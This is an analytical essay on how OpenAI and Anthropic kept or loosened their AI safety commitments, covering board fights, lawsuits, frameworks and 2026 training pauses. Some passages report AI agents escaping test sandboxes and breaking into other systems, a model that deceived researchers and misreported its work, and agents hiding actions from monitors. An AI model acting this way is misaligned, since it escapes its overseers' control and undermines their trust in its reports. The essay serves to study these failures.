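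The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay and work for his successor. If nine in ten employees had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with valuable models and contracts but hardly anyone to run them. According to the staff letter, directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That is a coherent position for a charity, but the same people would probably have resumed the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could restrain them, so even a director who cared only about safety had reason to give way.

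The employees' motives are hard to separate. Many expected to sell shares soon, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But in their letter they accused the board of endangering the mission, and some of them no doubt believed it. Besley and Ghatak had suggested a board of trustees to assure motivated staff that an organisation's mission would not change. OpenAI's board was very similar, yet the staff sided with the chief executive against it.

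The directors who fired Altman never publicly cited a broken safety commitment. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust in Altman, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had an interest in that conclusion, but the former directors have not described any dangerous launch that they were trying to stop. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that they explained their decision again in court in 2026. If the board had been able to show its staff a specific breach, it might have kept more of them.

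The episode still shows a weakness of any rule that binds only one company. Employees who dislike a board's decision can move to a competitor, but a statute would apply there too.

### The conversion and its conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed both not to object.

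The conversion went ahead in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation and the caps on investors' returns disappeared. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. In return for their consent, the attorneys general obtained several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
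- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model. Its chair may observe the corporation's board but not sit on it.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice before it makes major changes to its governance.

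The second condition is stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance purpose and profit. The condition is weaker in practice because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the conversion took effect. The committee could also face the resistance that defeated the board in 2023. But if it ordered a halt now, it would be using a power that two state governments had insisted on, and executives who ignored the order would risk a lawsuit.

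Glaeser and Shleifer argued that nonprofit status protects quality only if the founder cannot convert the organisation and keep the profits. The attorneys general were able to provide some of that protection because OpenAI's founders had chosen to set up a charity ten years earlier. The attorneys general had no comparable power over Google or Meta. The founders' ethos had thus given outside enforcers a power over the company that its later leaders could not simply remove.

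### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce the original mission by suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they "stole a charity". He asked the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the restructuring. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took about 90 minutes to decide that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the case.

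California allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said that he had believed Altman's reassurances until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, but the jury found that he had known by 2021 of the conduct he complained about. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that he had wanted a for-profit company himself, provided he could control it.

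The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict did not establish the claim OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt made to reporters, that it was still a "mission-driven organization". Two law professors had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit entity, which had made the nonprofit much richer. Musk said he would appeal to the region's federal appeals court, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact.

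A time limit on lawsuits suits a single, visible breach better than gradual drift. OpenAI moved away from its original form over ten years, through a subsidiary, several rounds of investment and a conversion. A plaintiff who sues at the first step may have little harm to prove, but may be too late after waiting for the last. Private enforcement also depends on someone having the right to sue and enough money to do it. In this case the plaintiff owned a rival developer, which gave the jury good reason to doubt his motives.

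### Computing power and testing time

Ownership rules are only a means of making a company keep its commitments, and OpenAI's record on particular commitments is mixed. In July 2023 it formed a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after Sutskever and Leike left.

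Although the promise contained a number, outsiders could not check it because they could not see who was using the computers. The number was also ambiguous. Taken literally, 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year, that amount would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three. An executive who read the promise literally and a researcher who expected a fifth of the company's computers could each have thought the other unreasonable.

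OpenAI could also have said that, ten months into a four-year promise, most of the computing power was still to come. It lost that defence when it dissolved the team, although it said other teams would continue the work. This is probably the clearest case of OpenAI failing to keep a costly commitment. No outside body could compel it to comply, and its mission was not enough to make it do so. However, the main evidence comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have had grievances.

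Safety testing before launches also became shorter. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024, according to The Washington Post, staff had to fit the tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week, and the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to test the o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing.

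OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and has argued that automation makes testing faster. Its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), plans for automated tests that can keep pace with frequent releases. Automation could explain much of the reduction in testing time, but it is less reassuring if some dangers take experts weeks to find. OpenAI had promised at the White House to test its models but not to spend any particular time on it, so a week of tests did not break the commitment. Companies can weaken a promise like this by shortening tests to meet a launch date, without having to admit a breach.

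### The clause about rivals

The April 2025 version of the framework also addressed competition directly. It defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level would make known kinds of severe harm much easier, and OpenAI will not release it without adequate safeguards. A Critical model could cause severe harm of a new kind and needs safeguards even while the company is developing it. But if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it accepts three further conditions:

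- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

There is a reasonable case for the clause. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will frustrate honest customers and prevent little harm. The clause is also better than a silent exception because the public acknowledgement is easy to check.

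The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI is compared with the careless rival. A developer can have better safeguards than a company with almost none, and its safeguards can still be poor. The first condition is stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

A less conspicuous passage of the framework may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other developers' models. A rival's conduct can therefore influence an ordinary decision without public acknowledgement, which the framework requires only when OpenAI formally adjusts its safeguards. The group then advises the company's leaders, who may reject its advice. OpenAI did not invoke the adjustment clause when it explained its release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026,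 saying instead that the model's safeguards met the normal standard.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 is the best evidence in its favour. In July it was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but the agents got out, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators agree that OpenAI lost control of more than 1,200 agents, in some cases for weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

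A second warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. By its own account, OpenAI faced "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Committing that computing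 power is in some ways more impressive than the pause, because the monitoring continues after training resumes.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days.

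The August measures are the closest OpenAI's pause commitment has come to a test. Under the framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. If it only forecasts that a model will reach that level, it promises extra safeguards but not a complete halt. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had set new requirements and, on 28 August, restarted its largest run. Because of this timing, it can argue that it kept its commitment.

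The argument depends on OpenAI's own judgement of when a suspicion became a rating and when its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it was still promising a revision.

### Restricted access and a cancelled release

GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September without its most advanced hacking abilities, which OpenAI at first reserved for a small group of testers. The company accepted that this would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to find and repair flaws in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model.

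That is a large improvement, but it is hard to say whether it is enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once. OpenAI also has other defences, including classifiers and monitoring, but outsiders cannot measure how well the whole system works.

Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI still had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month, so giving up a finished model was probably less expensive than it looks.

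OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 within two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing. OpenAI had said that GPT-6.1 was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by Mowshowitz quotes extracts from OpenAI's safety report on the new model that make it less clear what standard GPT-6.1 had failed to meet. In most tests of whether it acts as intended, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1, and it was better at evading monitors in some tests. The report doesn't compare it with GPT-6.1, which was cancelled,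 so it may still be a considerable improvement on that model. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the problems plainly but doubts that the company's precautions would be enough when they were most needed.

### Have the pauses ended?

| Measure | What OpenAI held back | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Ended after two weeks |
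| Hold on its largest run | Reinforcement learning for future versions of Astra | Ended on 28 August |
| September pause | Training of its most capable models | Ended on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October release | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Limits on hacking abilities | General access to Astra's most advanced functions | Still in force, with wider access for vetted customers |

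The main training pauses are over, and OpenAI is loosening its limits on access. On 5 November it gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding security flaws and working out how attackers could use them. The company planned to extend access within weeks to everyone it had approved for such work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

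Some of the new precautions have outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models must pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and that the company now prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

Outsiders had little chance to check the decision to resume. Training restarted on 1 October, but OpenAI did not publish its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, until 23 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's agents had found several ways out of the restricted systems, and that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses they used. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other flaws in an earlier review, including one that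 agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Why OpenAI held back

The simplest explanation for the training pauses is self-protection. An agent that can break into Hugging Face might also damage OpenAI's own systems or steal its research, so even a company with no interest in public safety would have stopped to repair its defences. Self-protection explains less of what OpenAI did afterwards, because the company had some choice about how long to hold back its largest run and how much computing power to use for monitoring.

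Fear of legal trouble became a more plausible motive as the incidents accumulated. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was also investigating AI developers. OpenAI had begun to write its safety policies with particular laws in mind. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it meets requirements in California and the European Union, while the *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices beyond current law. A company in this position would want a record of prompt, careful action whether or not its leaders felt remorse.

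The need to keep customers' trust explains OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra better than it explains the training pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for businesses that want to hand over long tasks to an agent, and a business can hardly do that if the agent opens applications without permission and misreports what it has done. The limits on hacking abilities are different because they lose OpenAI some legitimate customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been attacked.

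The planned share offering could have influenced OpenAI in either direction. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June and later postponed the listing until 2027. Investors pay for growth, so delay is costly, but another escape during the sale could have cost far more. Some sceptics told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial rather than safety reasons to delay going public. That may be true of the listing, but a company short of money would not normally choose to stop training its products.

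Ethos remains a credible part of the explanation. OpenAI's own researchers had objected to GPT-6.1, and its leaders listened. The company had also written its rule about Critical models in April 2025, when none of its models was near that level, and followed the rule when one reached it. But its rivals' behaviour made restraint easier. In mid-September the heads of four leading developers, including Altman, agreed publicly that the industry needed to slow down. In the inequality M + R + pF ≥ G, agreement among rivals lowers G, the gain from breaking a commitment, so a smaller M is enough.

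It is also unclear whether the ownership rules contributed anything. The Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt a release, but neither of OpenAI's two main accounts of the summer's delays mentions it. The November account says only that the committee may oversee the company's decisions. The executives may have paused on their own initiative or because they knew the committee would insist.

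### Telling the motives apart

Dated internal records would help most in judging whether ethos or fear explains OpenAI's decision. The framework requires OpenAI to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and an investigator could compare those records with legal advice and sales forecasts from the same weeks. Ethos would be the better explanation if safety staff asked for a pause and executives agreed before the lawyers became involved, and fear would be if executives resisted until Hugging Face disclosed the attack or a regulator called.

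Without such records, outsiders can look at which faults OpenAI considers serious enough to stop a release. Customers would have noticed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra almost at once. They are much less likely to notice that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors, and OpenAI released that model with additional safeguards. This pattern fits the commercial explanation slightly better, although OpenAI may have judged correctly that the safeguards were enough. A long delay over a danger that customers cannot see would be stronger evidence of ethos if no investigation were pending and a rival were already selling a comparable model. If OpenAI's share offering goes ahead in 2027, such a delay would be harder, because public shareholders would see the lost revenue in the next quarterly results.

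## Anthropic: a safety mission and a rewritten pause commitment

Anthropic's founders, who included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe. In September 2023 it became the first developer to publish a frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that pause commitment in February 2026, before its models reached the levels at which it expected the required safeguards to become very hard to achieve. No regulator or court could enforce the promise, so it depended almost entirely on the company's mission and reputation.

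### A trust with a say over the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can defend an expensive delay as part of the company's purpose. But the law gives them considerable freedom in weighing that purpose against shareholders' returns, so the choice of directors matters a great deal. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect directors. Under the original design, trustees with no financial stake in the company would elect a growing share of the board.

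Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they choose some of the people who can. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so those powers become less secure as investors' opposition to them grows. Some critics see little evidence in the Trust's membership or Anthropic's past conduct that the trustees would overrule the company's leaders, although they prefer the Trust to having none.

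The Trust had only a limited formal role in removing the pause commitment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, proposed changes. The board approved them after consulting the Trust, which had no veto. Anthropic's announcement of the change does not describe the trustees' advice.

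### The original if-then rule

The policy dealt with catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, caused directly by an AI model. Because nobody knew when models would become that dangerous, Anthropic promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a specified level of capability. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

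In the May 2025 version, the threshold for weapons of mass destruction was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. A model above it needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which included protection against persistent attempts at misuse and security strong enough to stop most criminals, terrorists and corporate spies from stealing the weights. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This kept the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch, whereas on the night before Challenger's last flight it had shifted to those who opposed the launch.

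If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that provided the same level of assurance. If it could not, it had to withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until the security standard was in place.

The commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its own requirements if a rival had reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In return, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. By 2025 this exception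 was in a footnote on the thirteenth page, and many readers thought the commitment was firmer than it was.

### What the policy achieved

When Anthropic announced the 2026 rewrite, it described the policy as "an internal forcing function" (Anthropic, 2026). The idea was that staff would build certain safeguards in time if they knew the company could not launch a model without them. Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other developers would copy the policy and compete to improve on it.

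There is reasonable evidence that the forcing function worked. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers to block misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something like that policy. The work involved many departments. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into live products without making them slow or expensive, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and companies that sold access to Anthropic's models had to run the same protections. A public goal backed by leadership helped staff get cooperation from colleagues with other priorities. Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

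Karnofsky's account suggests that a written promise can make an organisation's ethos more effective, because people who care about safety can point to it when they need help. He helped develop the idea of such policies, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he is frank about what went wrong. A more important limitation is that Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", so the commitment it kept took real work but did not threaten its market position.

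The race to the top had some success too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some developers built similar classifiers. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic, and note that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some of those companies might have acted anyway, since governments asked for frameworks at the Seoul summit, but governments could hardly have done so if no company had shown that such frameworks were practical.

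### Smaller changes before the rewrite

Anthropic had adjusted the policy several times before 2026. After the first year, it reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the text, according to its public record of updates (Anthropic, 2026). For example, one set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work.

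In 2023 Anthropic also promised to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a closely related commitment, to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below. Two months later it activated ASL-3, with ASL-4 still largely undefined.

Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to it. That may well be right. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and he thinks protecting against them in the time available would have been unrealistic.

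It is unclear by Barkett and colleagues' test whether these changes reflect learning or slipping standards. Anthropic published and explained all of them, which is more than some developers have done, and its reasons are plausible. However, each of these changes made the policy easier to satisfy, and the last came in the same month that Anthropic announced it had met the standard. A company learning from experience would probably find some rules too strict and others too lenient. Anthropic also added new thresholds in these years, so not every revision loosened the policy, but the commitments closest to taking effect became looser.

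### The new text

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the version it replaced.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Use equivalent temporary measures, or withdraw the model; pause training if security falls short | No general duty to pause |
| Careless competitors | Anthropic may lower its requirements | Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if its close rivals are all careful |
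| Protection against theft by states | Required at the higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | Standards to be defined later | Published goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus expert review of some risk reports |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. According to Williams and Freund, the main change is that the policy now starts with weaker requirements, which Anthropic will raise if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strict future requirements that Anthropic could lower if others were careless.

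An appendix sets out these conditions. Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can also make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

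Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation the public has most reason to fear. In the race model as well, a leader that is barely ahead takes few precautions. The condition about competitors is also hard to meet, because it requires strong evidence about each of them. If Anthropic had five close rivals, and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five would meet it is about 33%.

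The new version is stricter in one respect. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and the Trust must both approve the risk report, an approval the old footnote did not require. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Roadmaps and reviewers

In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic now relies mainly on public disclosure. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "ambitious, yet achievable" goals and reports whether it has met them. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. By April 2026 it had met two goals, launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both were within the company's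 control. Knowing whether the research produces security that can stop a state's attacks would be more informative, but Anthropic cannot promise such security.

The policy also requires a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about, and explain why the company decided to proceed. Outside experts must comment publicly on a report if it covers a highly capable model and the published version omits important information. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and are free to criticise it, but they cannot stop a release. Williams and Freund conclude that for the time being Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Karnofsky defends this narrow requirement by saying that Anthropic has hardly any experience of such reviews and few suitable reviewers to choose from, partly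 because many of its employees have friends in the small world of AI safety.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next four and a half months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a log of the changes. In early April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in situations the appendix did not cover, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This is a statement of intent, so later leaders could consider a pause and reject it without breaking a promise. The Trust's authority did grow at the end of April, when it gained the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

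The July changes are less reassuring. Anthropic now has to show the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance, and the rest receive a version with minimal cuts. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information, but fewer employees can now tell whether the public version is misleading.

Anthropic also revised the definition of a highly capable model, on which its promises to delay depend. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates overall AI progress. Suppose AI tools made research three times as productive, while other difficulties cut the underlying rate of progress to a third. The overall rate would be unchanged, so the model would not meet the acceleration test. Anthropic says it wants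 to identify the point at which AI improvement becomes self-reinforcing, and that this point has proved difficult to define. Because the company has had to redefine the threshold repeatedly, it is a weak basis for a promise that outsiders are supposed to check.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite, and the ambiguity of its thresholds is probably the most convincing. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the models would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

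Anthropic could still protect its own models despite the ambiguity, because the old rule required caution in cases of doubt, but the ambiguity weakened the case for asking everyone else to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and rivals. Some critics reply that agreement was unlikely before the danger was close, and that Anthropic gave up on the idea without trying a dramatic public step, such as a pause.

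Anthropic's next reason is slow government action. It complained that policymakers had come to emphasise competitiveness and growth, and that safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level. Its remaining argument is that no company could achieve the highest safeguards alone. It cites the example of a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions was "currently not possible". That is RAND's fifth level of security, whereas Williams and Freund equate ASL-4, the next security standard under the old policy, with the fourth. The quotation therefore supports Anthropic's argument less than it seems to. Karnofsky still thinks that Anthropic could meet the ASL-4 requirements in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

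Anthropic could have kept its commitment looking firm by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to reach. To its credit, it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

All three reasons rest on Anthropic's claim that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Under this argument, the mission itself becomes a reason to continue. In the inequality M + R + pF ≥ G, a stronger mission normally raises M, the value of keeping a promise. But for people who believe that the world is safer with their company at the frontier, it also raises G, the gain from breaking the promise, because keeping it would mean giving up influence over safety in addition to the revenue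 that a purely commercial developer would lose.

The argument may still be sincere and correct. A pause by one of several equal competitors might achieve little. But any developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their own pause commitments.

### Rigid promises and broken trust

Karnofsky goes further than the official explanation. He thinks firm pause commitments were a mistake from the start and that he shares the blame for them. A promise about a fast-changing technology helps only if the people making it foresee what will matter. If they don't, conscientious staff spend their time satisfying a rule instead of reducing risk, and their colleagues come to resent safety work in general.

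He also says that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, so everyone had a reason to find that the model had not. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic reached any unreasonable conclusions, but he felt the pressure. That pressure could have mattered on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the thresholds, the ability to fully replace a junior researcher. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case, not an automatic pause, and Anthropic published a report on the model's risks anyway. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

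This is a good argument against having the company judge its own models, but a weaker one against the pause commitment. An outside evaluator with no stake in the launch could have decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would have removed much of the pressure while keeping the commitment to pause. Karnofsky's concern about the shortage of suitable evaluators is fair, but a firm promise to use them would have encouraged people to set up such organisations.

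He does not expect any frontier developer to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He had been pressing for the change since February 2025, a year before it happened, which suggests that it was not a sudden reaction to a rival's launch. So for much of the time the public was relying on the pause commitment, the person who later led its rewriting did not think Anthropic should be bound by it.

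Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, although the views are their own. They disliked the change at first but became more positive about it. They think Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the commitment until it had to use the exception, or drop the commitment openly and offer something else. They prefer the last option because it is more honest than maintaining a promise that nobody will carry out. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, whereas a report that admits a high risk and defends the release will attract less attention.

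Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. Neither would have been very expensive. Anthropic did not adopt them, which suggests that it wanted more freedom than it needed to deal with careless competitors, although it may have doubted that they would do much good.

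Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Defenders answer that the policy always allowed for revision and contained an exception for when a rival was acting dangerously. Both points are true, but Anthropic replaced the policy rather than invoking the exception. Karnofsky himself accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. Anthropic did at least announce the change early, which gave people who disagreed time to respond that they would not have had if it had waited until the week of a launch.

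Public anger was the main penalty for withdrawing the promise, and it seems to have been bearable. Anthropic still attracted plenty of investors when it listed on the stock market about nine months later, though it may have lost some recruits or goodwill that the share sale does not reflect.

### Limits that held

Anthropic has kept other limits when doing so was likely to be expensive. In a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, it kept its restrictions on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. A supplier that refuses a government's terms risks losing the contract and making a powerful enemy. Even some critics of the new policy gave Anthropic credit for this. The company also paused some training in the summer of 2026, and in November it held back new models because its classifiers were not good enough.

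The Pentagon restrictions probably differ from the pause commitment most importantly in how much a competitor can undo. If a rival sells the Pentagon a model for surveillance, Anthropic has still kept its own model from being used that way. People who think taking part would be wrong have just as much reason to refuse when someone else agrees. A pause is meant to reduce the total danger from AI, and a rival that carries on can cancel much of the benefit. Limits on what a company will take part in may therefore survive competition better than promises to produce a particular result.

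Restrictions on use are also easier to recognise. Anthropic and the Pentagon both knew which uses were in dispute, whereas Anthropic's own experts could not agree on whether a model had reached a threshold. Staff can refuse a clear request, but when test results are uncertain, they have a reason to continue while they collect more evidence.

Anthropic's November delay was to last about six weeks. At the same weekly cost, a two-year pause would cost about 17 times as much, and the actual cost would be higher because customers and researchers would leave for competitors. Anthropic could also choose the timing and length of its 2026 pauses and knew it could end them, but the old commitment would have required it to stop until it had safeguards it did not know how to build.

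Commercial and legal interests may also explain these acts of restraint. Some customers and recruits may prefer a company that refuses surveillance work, and weak classifiers could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits or regulation. But even if its motives were entirely sincere, choosing restraint at the time is different from promising it in advance. Rivals deciding whether to slow down and governments deciding whether to legislate need to know what Anthropic will do next year. Its good conduct this year helps them guess, but they cannot hold the company to repeating it.

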